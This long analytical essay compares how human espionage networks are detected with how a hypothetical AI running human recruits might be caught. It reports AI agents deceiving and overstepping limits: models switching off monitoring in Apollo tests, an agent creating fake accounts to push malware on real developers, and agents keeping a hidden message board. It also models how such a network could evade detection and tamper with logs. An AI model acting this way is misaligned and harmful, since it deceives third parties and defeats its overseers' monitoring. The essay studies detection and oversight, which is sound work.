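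Ding copied far more than Xu got from GE, yet his sentence was about a twentieth as long. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors usually use messages, payments or a documented relationship to prove that someone intended to help a foreign government. Prosecutors had all three for Xu, an intelligence officer who kept a diary.

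### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, used support staff overseas who could look up customers' details. Criminals bribed some of them to copy names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency.

Coinbase's monitoring had caught staff opening records without a business reason, and the company had fired them. On 11 May 2025 it received an email demanding $20 million to keep the stolen data private. Coinbase told regulators that it did not link the separate incidents to a single campaign until it received this email. The thefts had begun in December 2024 and affected 69,461 customers. Coinbase refused to pay, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction, and estimated its costs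 at $180 million to $400 million.

Reuters reported in June 2025 that part of the scheme came to light in January, when an employee at TaskUs, a contractor in Indore, India, was caught photographing her work screen with her own phone. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former support agent.

Photographing a screen leaves no file-transfer record, though the system may still log that the employee opened the page. In the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets*, prosecutors say a couple who worked at Google and another technology company photographed hundreds of screens over several months, including about 24 the night before a trip to Iran.

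### How cases begin and how they fail

No agency seems to publish a breakdown of how investigations into corporate spying begin. The nearest figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, whose 2024 study covered 1,921 cases of fraud by employees. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them, and more than half the tips came from other employees. The cases include bribery, but few involve trade secrets, so the share of espionage cases exposed by tips could be very different.

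Some cases have started in other ways. In 2007 customs officers at Chicago's main airport stopped Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer who had a one-way ticket to Beijing and more than 1,000 company documents. In 2011 engineers from American Superconductor found a Chinese wind turbine running software that their company had not released. An employee in Austria had sold the code to the turbine's manufacturer.

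In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) counted 1,485 people identified as spies in the United States from 1990 to 2019. Companies were the victims in 16.3 per cent of cases. About two thirds of the offences against the government were violations of arms export law, and without those the companies' share rises to roughly 36 per cent. Both figures leave out thefts that companies never noticed or chose not to report.

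Prosecutors often struggle to prove the link to a foreign government. A judge convicted Jin of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage, much as happened to Ding. In February 2026 a jury acquitted a former Federal Reserve adviser of conspiring to steal data for Chinese intelligence (Berg 2026, *Ex-Fed Adviser Acquitted Of Espionage Conspiracy Charge*). That July the Justice Department permanently dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company accused of seeking DuPont's method for making white pigment. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, suggests civil lawsuits and trade measures as alternatives, because criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result.

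#### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to find and prosecute Chinese economic spying. One of its aims was to pursue "non-traditional collectors", including university researchers, and many cases depended on whether a scientist had disclosed ties to China. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the initiative's cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage.

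Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of hiding his work with a Beijing university from NASA, which may not fund cooperation with China. At his trial in 2021, an FBI agent admitted giving the University of Tennessee false information that Hu was linked to the Chinese military. Agents had also followed Hu and his son for nearly two years. The jury could not agree, and the judge then acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA. His lawyer told Times Higher Education (*China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*) that the FBI, under orders to find Chinese economic espionage, had "concocted a crime where one did not exist".

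Hu lost his job and got it back only in 2022. *Professor Acquittal*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts his ordeal at three and a half years. Prosecutors dropped their case against another engineer, Gang Chen of MIT, in January 2022, and the department ended the initiative the next month. The initiative also harmed scientists who were never charged. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 42 per cent said they were afraid to do research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country.

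### Staff who could help an AI handler

An AI handler would have good reasons to recruit people at AI developers, cloud companies and their suppliers. These recruits might give it computing power or a copy of a model, or warn it of an investigation. Suppliers' staff may be easier to reach, as the Coinbase case suggests. A recruit might believe the work was only a paid talk, as Zheng could have at first. The FBI lured Xu to Brussels, where he was arrested, but it could not catch an AI handler this way.

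The test network would be harder to find if companies didn't report the insiders they caught. Suppose four of its forty members work at four different companies, and each company catches its own insider. Police need reports from at least two of the companies to compare cases. The chance of getting them is about 26 per cent if each company has a one in four chance of reporting, and about 95 per cent if each has a three in four chance. Coinbase knew about all its own incidents and still connected them only after it received a ransom demand, which an AI handler might have no reason to send.

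The law might not cover these recruits either. Stealing secrets for an AI that serves no government would not meet the definition of economic espionage, and a recruit who thought the work was legitimate would lack the intent needed for trade-secret theft.

#### What AI developers have said

In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Its policy did not require this protection to stop employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. That July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which staff could know about new projects and added fingerprint checks to some rooms.

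Requiring two approvals should help against a small number of recruits. If two of the 100 people who can approve access are recruits and the company picks the second approver at random, a recruit's request has about a 1 per cent chance of going to the other recruit. An honest approver might still approve a request that looks routine.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of keeping central records of its most important development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Such a search could connect incidents that looked minor on their own, like those at Coinbase. It would be less reliable if the AI handler could change the records, or if the searching AI was a copy of the same model and shared its aims.

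#### Records that the AI could alter

Logs are useful only if the insider and the handler can't change them. An AI with enough control over an employer's systems could delete a record or dismiss an alert before anyone saw it. In tests that Apollo Research published in December 2024, several models sometimes switched off a monitoring system that interfered with their goal. The tests were artificial and the models are now old, but the results show why a company shouldn't assume that its logs are safe from its own AI.

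The evidence in the three cases would not all have been equally exposed:

| Evidence | Case | Who held it | Could an AI in control of the employer's systems alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File transfers | Ding | Employer | Yes |
| Badge scans and entrance video | Ding | Employer | Yes, if stored on those systems |
| Customer records opened by staff | Coinbase | Employer or contractor | Yes |
| Appearance at an investor conference | Ding | Organisers and audience | No |
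| Handler's diary | Xu | Apple | No |
| Employee's confession | Xu | FBI | No |

If an AI had erased Google's transfer logs, the company would still have learnt about the conference, but it could not have used the logs to find out what Ding had taken. The FBI later found the files in his personal account, but Google hosted that account too, so an AI with wide enough access might have deleted the files as well as the logs. If another company had kept a copy of the logs on a system the AI could not change, investigators would still have had that evidence and could have seen which records were missing from Google's copy.

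## How long sources stay undetected, and why

Detection latency is the time between a source's first secret act and the source's exposure. Google, for example, noticed Linwei Ding's copying more than 19 months after he began. Detection latency can be much longer than the spying itself, because some sources stop years before anyone finds them. Robert Lipka had been out of touch with Soviet intelligence for 22 years when the FBI arrested him.

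Robert Hanssen also did no spying for much of the time he went undetected. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General divides his spying into three periods: November 1979 to spring 1981, October 1985 to December 1991, and July 1999 to his arrest in February 2001. These add up to a little over nine of the 21 years before he was caught. He passed nothing in the other twelve, though he made one failed approach to a Russian officer in 1993.

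### American spies since 1947

In a 2017 study, Herbig grouped 209 Americans by the year they started spying and recorded how long they spied, which is not quite the same as how long they stayed undetected.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
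| Spied for one to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

The share of spies with long careers fell from 37 to 26 per cent, a decline Herbig calls heartening. The fall comes entirely from the larger number of people stopped at the start, as the FBI became better at catching beginners. Among those who did pass information, 40 per cent of the earliest group and 42 per cent of the 1980s group lasted five years or more. That share fell only in the latest group, to 25 per cent.

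All these figures leave out spies who were never caught. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) adds that public data also miss spies whose cases remain secret and many whom the government chose not to prosecute. An older study of 54 cases, cited in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), has the same gap. Most of the spies in that study had been active for two years or less.

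The latest group is also biased towards short careers. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and someone who began in 1995 and is still hidden won't be counted unless investigators find them. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) counted 37 people who began in or after 1990, about seven of whom had spied for more than five years. By 2017 the count had risen to 67, twelve of whom had spied that long. Some of the people added had started after the first count, and prosecutors were bringing more cases over leaks and illegal exports, so the increase doesn't show how many spies the first count missed.

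### A constant chance of exposure

If a source has the same chance *h* of exposure every year, the chance of staying hidden for *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. When *h* is 20 per cent, 80 per cent of sources are still hidden after one year, 33 per cent after five and 11 per cent after ten.

This model gives a rough estimate of how much the date of the count distorts the figure for Herbig's latest group. Suppose 41 per cent of sources still last five years, about the same as in the earlier groups, so *h* is about 16 per cent. If equal numbers start each year for 25 years, only 31 per cent of those caught by the end of that period will have lasted five years. The date of the count could therefore explain more than half of the fall from 41 to 25 per cent. The remaining six percentage points amount to about three people out of 48, too few to show that long careers have become rarer.

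The risk to real sources varies from year to year. In Herbig's earliest group, 23 per cent of those who passed information had finished spying within a year. After that, about 15 per cent of those still spying finished each year until the fifth.

Differences between sources could produce this pattern even if no source gets better at spying. If half of them have a 50 per cent chance of exposure each year and the other half have a 5 per cent chance, the average in the first year is 27.5 per cent. After five years nearly all the high-risk sources have been exposed, and the average for those still undetected is about 7 per cent.

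The risk of detection also changes with events, and a source may stop spying when it rises. Hanssen stopped in 1981 after his wife found him in their basement reading a message from Soviet military intelligence. He stopped again in December 1991 and later said he had felt guilty. The inspector general was sceptical of this explanation, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA had begun a new search for moles.

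### Why four sources lasted so long

Three Americans who spied for Cuba had careers comparable to Hanssen's or longer. Ana Montes agreed to spy in late 1984 and lasted nearly 17 years. Kendall Myers, the State Department analyst, began in 1979 and lasted 30. Victor Manuel Rocha, a diplomat who became American ambassador to Bolivia, was a Cuban source by 1981. The FBI arrested him in December 2023, after he boasted about his work to an undercover officer posing as a Cuban contact. He later pleaded guilty.

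If a source had a 20 per cent risk of being detected each year, the chance of lasting 42 years, as Rocha did, would be about one in 12,000. At 5 per cent, it would be about one in nine. Rocha's yearly risk was probably low for most of that time.

None of the three Cuban sources spied mainly for money, so they had no sudden wealth to explain. Montes and Myers also relied heavily on memory instead of carrying documents out of the office. But investigators had chances to catch Montes, Rocha and Hanssen earlier. Much less is public about the missed chances in Myers's case.

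#### Trust in colleagues

The FBI based its internal security on trust. In 25 years it reinvestigated Hanssen's background once, and it never gave him a polygraph test or asked for a detailed statement of his finances. He deposited KGB cash in an account in his own name at a bank a block from headquarters. He later said that a serious financial disclosure requirement would have done the most to deter him.

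Colleagues knew Hanssen as a devout Catholic, an anti-communist and a father of six, which did not fit their idea of a Soviet source. Rocha told the undercover officer that he had passed himself off as right-wing.

Montes's superiors knew she had given false information about her past when she applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). A 1991 review still raised some concern about her honesty, but the agency renewed her access to secrets, partly because the deception was six years old. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General records that she then asked for her security file. The agency released the investigative material to her, and she photographed it for the Cubans.

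#### A mistaken picture of the culprit

In the search for Hanssen, the FBI wrongly suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA officer. Kelley had broken the case of Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying for Moscow, but Hanssen, who worked at the FBI, warned the Russians before the bureau could catch Bloch in the act. In CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley said that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the case, and that investigators had ruled out everyone but him.

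The investigators gave Kelley a polygraph test on a pretext, and he passed. They then sent a man posing as a Russian officer to his door to offer him a passport and an escape route. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning. His lawyer told CBS that the investigators took both results as signs of an exceptionally skilful spy. They also found a map in his home that showed his jogging routes in a local park, and mistook it for a map of places for exchanging documents with the Russians.

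Both test results should have made the investigators less sure of Kelley's guilt. Suppose they were 80 per cent sure beforehand, and that a spy was half as likely as an innocent man to pass the polygraph and a third as likely to report the visitor. If the two results were independent, their confidence should have fallen to 40 per cent. If they would also have counted failing the tests as evidence of guilt, no result could have cleared him.

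Investigators confronted Kelley in August 1999, and the CIA suspended him for 21 months, according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*. About a third of the team believed he was telling the truth, according to CBS. David Szady, who ran the investigation, defended the focus on Kelley, saying the leads and the lost cases had pointed to the CIA. The Justice Department's inspector general agreed that choosing Kelley at first was understandable, but criticised the team for not reconsidering. Several senior managers had serious doubts but let the FBI send prosecutors a report that expressed none.

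The FBI apologised to Kelley, who was innocent, five months after arresting Hanssen, according to The Washington Times (2011). A former CIA officer wrote in ClearanceJobs that he and colleagues had also come under suspicion and lost their posts before investigators cleared them.

#### Clues held by different offices

In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. Wauck, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed the matter. No rule required the supervisor to pass the report on, and the bureau had no central office for collecting such reports.

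In the Montes case, different agencies held the clues. The DIA had a colleague's report about her, while the FBI had a profile of an unnamed source working for Cuba. FBI agents were surprised to learn that the Defense Department had no central database of all its staff. They were checking possible employers one at a time and had not yet reached the Defense Department when the DIA suggested Montes.

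#### Reluctance to look

In late 1986 the FBI learnt that Moscow had arrested its sources Martynov and Motorin. A task force tried to list everyone at the bureau who had known about them, but the records were too poor. The task force investigated nobody, and in September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. A separate team began reviewing old allegations in date order. By late 1988 it had reached only the 1960s, and the FBI abandoned the project the following summer.

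During the later search for the mole, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until it identified Hanssen. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent arrested for spying in 1996, had told the bureau it might want to look at Hanssen. In early 1999 another agent, Thomas Kimmel, urged the bureau to search its own ranks. Kimmel told CBS that officials replied they were 99.9 per cent sure it had no spy.

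The CIA seems to have missed a similar warning about Rocha. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that a Cuban defector had named him to Félix Rodríguez, a former CIA officer, in about 2006. Rodríguez passed the tip to the agency, but neither he nor the CIA believed it, and Rocha remained free for another 17 years.

### How fast each route works

How long a source stays undetected depends on how long it takes for a lead to appear and how long investigators take to act on it. The table shows both times for some of the cases already described, with the second counted from the lead that eventually worked. Each row is a single case, so the times are not averages.

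| Route | Source | First act to lead | Lead to arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign government passes on an offer | Nathan Laatsch | Less than a month | About two months |
| Polygraph test | Harold Nicholson | 16 months | 13 months |
| Company's computer records | Linwei Ding | 19 months | Three months |
| Unexplained money | Aldrich Ames | Four and a half years | Over four years |
| Relative's report | John Walker | 17 years | Six months |
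| File bought from Russia | Robert Hanssen | 21 years | Three months |
| Copied archive | Robert Lipka | About 27 years | About four years |

An offer to spy can expose the volunteer within days if it reaches an honest official. Computer records could expose a source nearly as fast if somebody checked them immediately. Relatives and colleagues may notice something suspicious early but say nothing for years.

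Information from inside the sponsoring service comes last here because investigators can't get it until someone defects or sells it. It can then expose a source quickly, as Igor Gouzenko's documents exposed Alan Nunn May. Once investigators have a suspect, posing as a handler can also produce proof quickly. The FBI used someone posing as a Cuban officer to get proof against Myers in only seven weeks.

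### When the work takes only weeks

An AI handler may not need sources who last for decades. Its network might need only weeks to do its work, and investigators would have to find it before then to stop it. The men who burnt the Leyton warehouse for the Wagner Group did it in one night. Detectives made their first arrest three weeks later, quickly enough to prevent the planned attack in Mayfair but too late to prevent the fire.

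Suppose the test network needs six weeks, and each of its forty recruits has a 20 per cent yearly chance of exposure. Each recruit then has about a 2.5 per cent chance of exposure in that time, but police have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the forty.

Police must also find that recruit early enough to stop the others. If they need two weeks to get from the first recruit to the AI, they must find someone in the first four weeks, and their chance of doing so falls to 50 per cent. If they need three months, they will always be too late. But if the network's work takes a year, even a three-month investigation would almost certainly finish in time.

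These results are optimistic about detection because they assume that each recruit's risk of being caught is independent of the others' and that any one of them can lead police to the AI. The 20 per cent figure is only an illustration. People hired online for crude tasks may be much easier to catch than Montes, while those doing ordinary errands may give nobody a reason to investigate.

The useful ways to detect a six-week operation are therefore reports of suspicious job offers, evidence from the first crime and company records checked immediately. A defector who appears ten years later would not help. The causes of delay in the Hanssen and Montes cases could also recur. A developer may be as slow to suspect its own model as the FBI was to suspect its own agents, and police forces in different cities may each receive one odd complaint without knowing about the others.

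Some work would take an AI much longer. To place a recruit inside a government agency, it would have to wait for that person to apply, pass the checks and gain access to secrets. Montes was already working for the Cubans when she applied to the DIA in June 1985. She started that September but did not receive formal access to the most sensitive intelligence until February 1986. A network that depended on such recruits would give counterintelligence more time to find it by slower methods.

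## Could a network run by an AI stay hidden?

There are good arguments that the test network could last for years, and good arguments that somebody would soon find it. The case for concealment runs like this:

1. Informants and files from inside the sponsoring service exposed most of the sources who lasted longest.
2. An AI handler has no colleagues who might defect or sell its files.
3. Unwitting recruits cannot inform on an AI they have never heard of.
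4. A network run by an AI should therefore last longer than one run by people.

The first premise is only partly true. Files from Moscow exposed Robert Lipka and Robert Hanssen, but not John Walker or Ana Montes. A source who has lasted 20 years has also already escaped exposure by colleagues, relatives and banks, so an informant is one of the few dangers left. Colleagues, relatives and banks expose many careless sources much earlier, and forty people hired online would probably include some careless ones.

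The second premise is true, but an AI can leave files of its own besides its developer's transcripts. AI agents working together, for example, need somewhere to leave messages. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AI agents involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had used an internal OpenAI software store as a message board for weeks. They shared login details and assignments there, and made another board after OpenAI deleted the first. An investigator who found such a board would have something close to a spy service's internal file.

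The third premise holds only until somebody suspects a recruit, because even an unwitting one has messages that police can read.

The case for exposure starts from the number of people involved:

1. Every recruit, and everyone who turns the AI down, might bring it to somebody's attention.
2. Many small chances of this add up to a large one.
3. The AI depends on companies that carry its messages and payments, and these companies keep records.
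4. Somebody will therefore probably notice a recruit, and the records will lead to the rest.

But the records help mainly after police have found one recruit, and couriers never go through security vetting. So the argument holds only if somebody notices a recruit in some other way.

### How small chances add up

If each of *n* recruits has an independent chance *h* of being exposed in a year, the chance that all of them stay hidden for that year is (1 − *h*)^*n*. For forty recruits, this is 13 per cent when *h* is 5 per cent and 67 per cent when *h* is 1 per cent. The chance that at least one recruit is exposed within a year passes 50 per cent at 14 recruits when *h* is 5 per cent, and at 69 recruits when *h* is 1 per cent.

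Refusals add to the risk. If a hundred people turn the AI down and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 13 per cent. If each recruit also has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, the chance that the network gets through the year without an exposure or a report is less than 2 per cent.

Nobody knows the real rates, and one recruit's chance of exposure is probably not independent of the others'. The AI might give all forty the same cover story, and a story that satisfies one recruit's family will probably satisfy others. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody ever questions the story, and that otherwise each recruit has a 10 per cent chance of exposure. The average risk is still 5 per cent, but the chance that all forty stay hidden rises from 13 to 51 per cent. If the story is bad, though, police can expect four exposures in the year, which gives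 them more cases to compare.

A more serious objection is that finding a recruit need not reveal the network. Police may charge a courier with theft and close the case. The table shows the chance that the network stays hidden for a year, depending on how often an exposed recruit leads investigators to the AI:

| Exposures that lead to the AI | 5% risk for each recruit | 1% risk for each recruit |
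|---|---|---|
| All | 13% | 67% |
| Half | 36% | 82% |
| One in ten | 82% | 96% |

If only the five people who know about the AI could lead police to it, and each had a 5 per cent risk of exposure, the AI would have a 77 per cent chance of staying hidden. The argument that police would find a first recruit is therefore much stronger than the argument that they would uncover the network. They will probably find someone, but may not learn that the person works for an AI.

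### An AI agent with false identities

There seems to be no public case of an AI secretly running a network of people for its own ends. The best evidence of how an AI agent might deceive strangers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

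In 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

The worst sequence began with an error in Mythos 5's instructions, which wrongly ruled out the intended route to the data, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. The model detected that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and picked a project there that it inferred was a source of the machine's software. It opened an account under a false identity and offered the project's developers, who had no connection with the test, a code change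 containing hidden malware.

Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the malware and warned the project's maintainer. Mythos 5 then altered the code, argued with him and used a second false account to vouch for the first, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The model planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second account's comment so that it would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of its reasoning reproduced by Willison (2026), a blogger who quotes AISI's technical report. Demir began to doubt himself, but ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change.

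AISI found out separately on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

An AI handler would find it useful to invent people who support one another. But Mythos 5 did not recruit, pay or supervise anyone, and it was pursuing a task that AISI had set. A stranger and a network alert both caught it within days. The alert came from AISI's own computers, and an AI running on hacked machines might not have triggered one.

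It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 took its targets to be real people or part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

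Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether such improvements came from better training or from the newer models realising they were being tested.

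Researchers also disagree about what the incident means. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She said she worries more about people who deliberately equip AI agents to do harm. If she is right, investigators are more likely to meet a human handler using AI than an AI acting as the handler. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, gives more weight to the fact that AI agents from several developers have used methods nobody authorised, even though the developers have enormous incentives to prevent this.

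### Hiring people through a website

An AI doesn't need false identities to hire people. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks publicly listed there on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker. Of these tasks, 99 came through automated channels, which a person can also use. One account using these channels posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart.

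Some of the tasks resembled the errands in the test network and would not look secret to a worker. In seven automated postings, the task was to telephone a public library and send the answers to a web address where software would collect them. Another account, called "Claude", requested photographs of a glacier with the location recorded.

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to catch abusive postings, such as offers to pay for new accounts in bulk or requests to continue on another messaging app. The rules flagged 52 postings, or 17 per cent, with only one false alarm. This result likely overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same postings by hand. The count is also rough, since the six kinds of abuse they describe add up to only 35 postings. None of the seven rules would flag a request to deliver a parcel.

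The study also changes the calculation for refusals, because the median posting attracted 29 applications, so an AI could wait for people to come to it. If it hired one person from each of 40 such postings, it would turn away about 1,120 of roughly 1,160 applicants. If each rejected applicant had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting the advert, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 33 per cent. More people would know of the AI's offers than if it had approached a hundred people privately, but each would have less reason to be suspicious.

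Few of these tasks led to work. Of 37 postings marked as completed, 35 showed that no worker had been hired. The study also does not establish that any AI agent acted against its user's wishes, or that anyone worked for an AI agent over a long period.

### Would investigators recognise an AI?

Automated accounts leave signs that could identify them. On RentAHuman, they posted in rapid bursts, reused nearly identical wording and sometimes asked for results to be sent to an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could use. But most such signs appear only when somebody compares several conversations, so police who have only the one conversation on a caught recruit's phone would miss them.

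Demir's experience suggests that a single conversation may not be enough for someone to recognise an AI. He was suspicious, knew about software and correctly judged the code to be malicious, yet he told Reuters he had not realised he was arguing with an AI. The RentAHuman workers had even fewer clues, because the site's data described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from automated channels.

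Police don't have this difficulty when the recruit chose to talk to a chatbot, though they would if an AI had posed as an employer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told a companion on the chatbot app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen. It replied that this was "very wise". The judge found that such encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead.

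Even if police recognised AI writing, they would still have to find out who had chosen the tasks. Suppose 1,000 accounts are recruiting people for crimes online. One belongs to an AI handler, and 300 belong to gangs or foreign services that use AI to write their messages. A perfect test for AI writing would flag 301 accounts, but only one would belong to the AI handler, so a detective's best first guess about any flagged account would be that a human criminal was running it.

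The AI's instructions and the reasoning it wrote before acting would be better evidence, but probably only the owner of the computers has them. These records can also be incomplete. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that at one point in the AISI incident the smaller model refused to assist with the plans in that reasoning instead of summarising it.

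Police could find all forty recruits without learning that an AI was behind them. That would stop the current tasks, but the AI could advertise again. Hiring forty new people for one task each would cost $1,000 in total at RentAHuman's median price. A human intelligence service that loses forty sources may need years to replace them, so misidentifying the handler matters more here than in most spy cases.

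### AI tools for defenders

Investigators can use AI too. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) tested whether language models could detect a hostile AI teammate. They used records of 25 quiz games, each with three people and an AI assistant that helped for ten rounds and then worked against the team. The models received the players' chat, their choices and how much they trusted one another, but not the questions.

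Given ten rounds, the two best models were right about 82 and 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Given a single round, the standard models classified every assistant as helpful. A small model with extra training flagged every treacherous round, but also flagged 17.8 per cent of the helpful ones.

All the models in the experiment are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the researchers did not test an opponent trying to fool the detector. An AI handler might also treat most of its recruits well. It could pay the twenty-five on time for real errands and deceive them only about the purpose, so the conversation would look like one with a good employer.

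Searching a developer's records for a known kind of incident has worked better. After models in tests had broken into outside organisations' systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which happened in January and which the company found in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

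A developer can therefore search on a huge scale. But Anthropic overlooked one incident for about seven months, even though it knew what it was looking for. A search for signs of hacking might miss a polite message about a parcel.

### When nobody has committed a crime

The law affects what police can do with a recruit. In English law, someone who carries out a criminal act without knowing the facts that make it criminal is an "innocent agent", and responsibility normally falls on whoever used them. Krook points out that responsibility cannot fall on an AI that hired the person, because an AI is not a legal person and cannot have criminal intent. The AI's user may have asked only for something lawful, and its developer may not have foreseen what it would do. Many people could then have contributed to a crime for which nobody is legally responsible.

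Krook proposes making users and the people they hire strictly liable for commonly known risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. He would also make developers liable for public harm, but rejects punishing the AI itself as impractical.

Strict liability might make people more careful about whom they work for, but it could also make a network harder to expose. The twenty-five who think they have an ordinary employer are useful witnesses partly because they have nothing to fear. A recruit who discovered the truth would be less likely to ring the police if that meant confessing. Prosecutors could offer immunity, but that negotiation can easily fail, as it did after Jerry Whitworth wrote anonymously to the FBI. Placing most of the liability on users and developers would avoid this problem.

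### Who is responsible for looking?

Graves lists several American bodies that already examine AI systems: the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the intelligence agencies' research fund and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They check whether a model behaves well in general, performs as specified or has been breached. In her view, none of this work fully establishes whether a trusted system is still trustworthy. The counterintelligence officers she proposes would address that question only for their own agency's models, and would have no reason to look for an AI's couriers in another city.

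Developers are better placed to detect such a network because they can read what their models write, but they have commercial reasons not to publish what they find. They can also limit what outsiders see. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents and published its analysis of AISI's, but eWeek reported in September 2026 that the company had kept its latest Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing.

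The police may not hear of such cases. When The Record asked whether anyone had contacted law enforcement about possible computer crimes in the AISI incident, the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately respond. A detective who did take on such a case would have little guidance. AI Investigations, an online guide for people who examine AI failures, noted in June 2026 that the work had no established method or shared standard of evidence.

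Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people create AI agents and give them their tasks, so people have to take responsibility for what the agents do. Clearer liability would give developers and users a reason to watch their systems. It would help much less with an AI running on hacked computers, because the owners don't know it is there. The police force that first arrested one of its recruits would probably have to find it.
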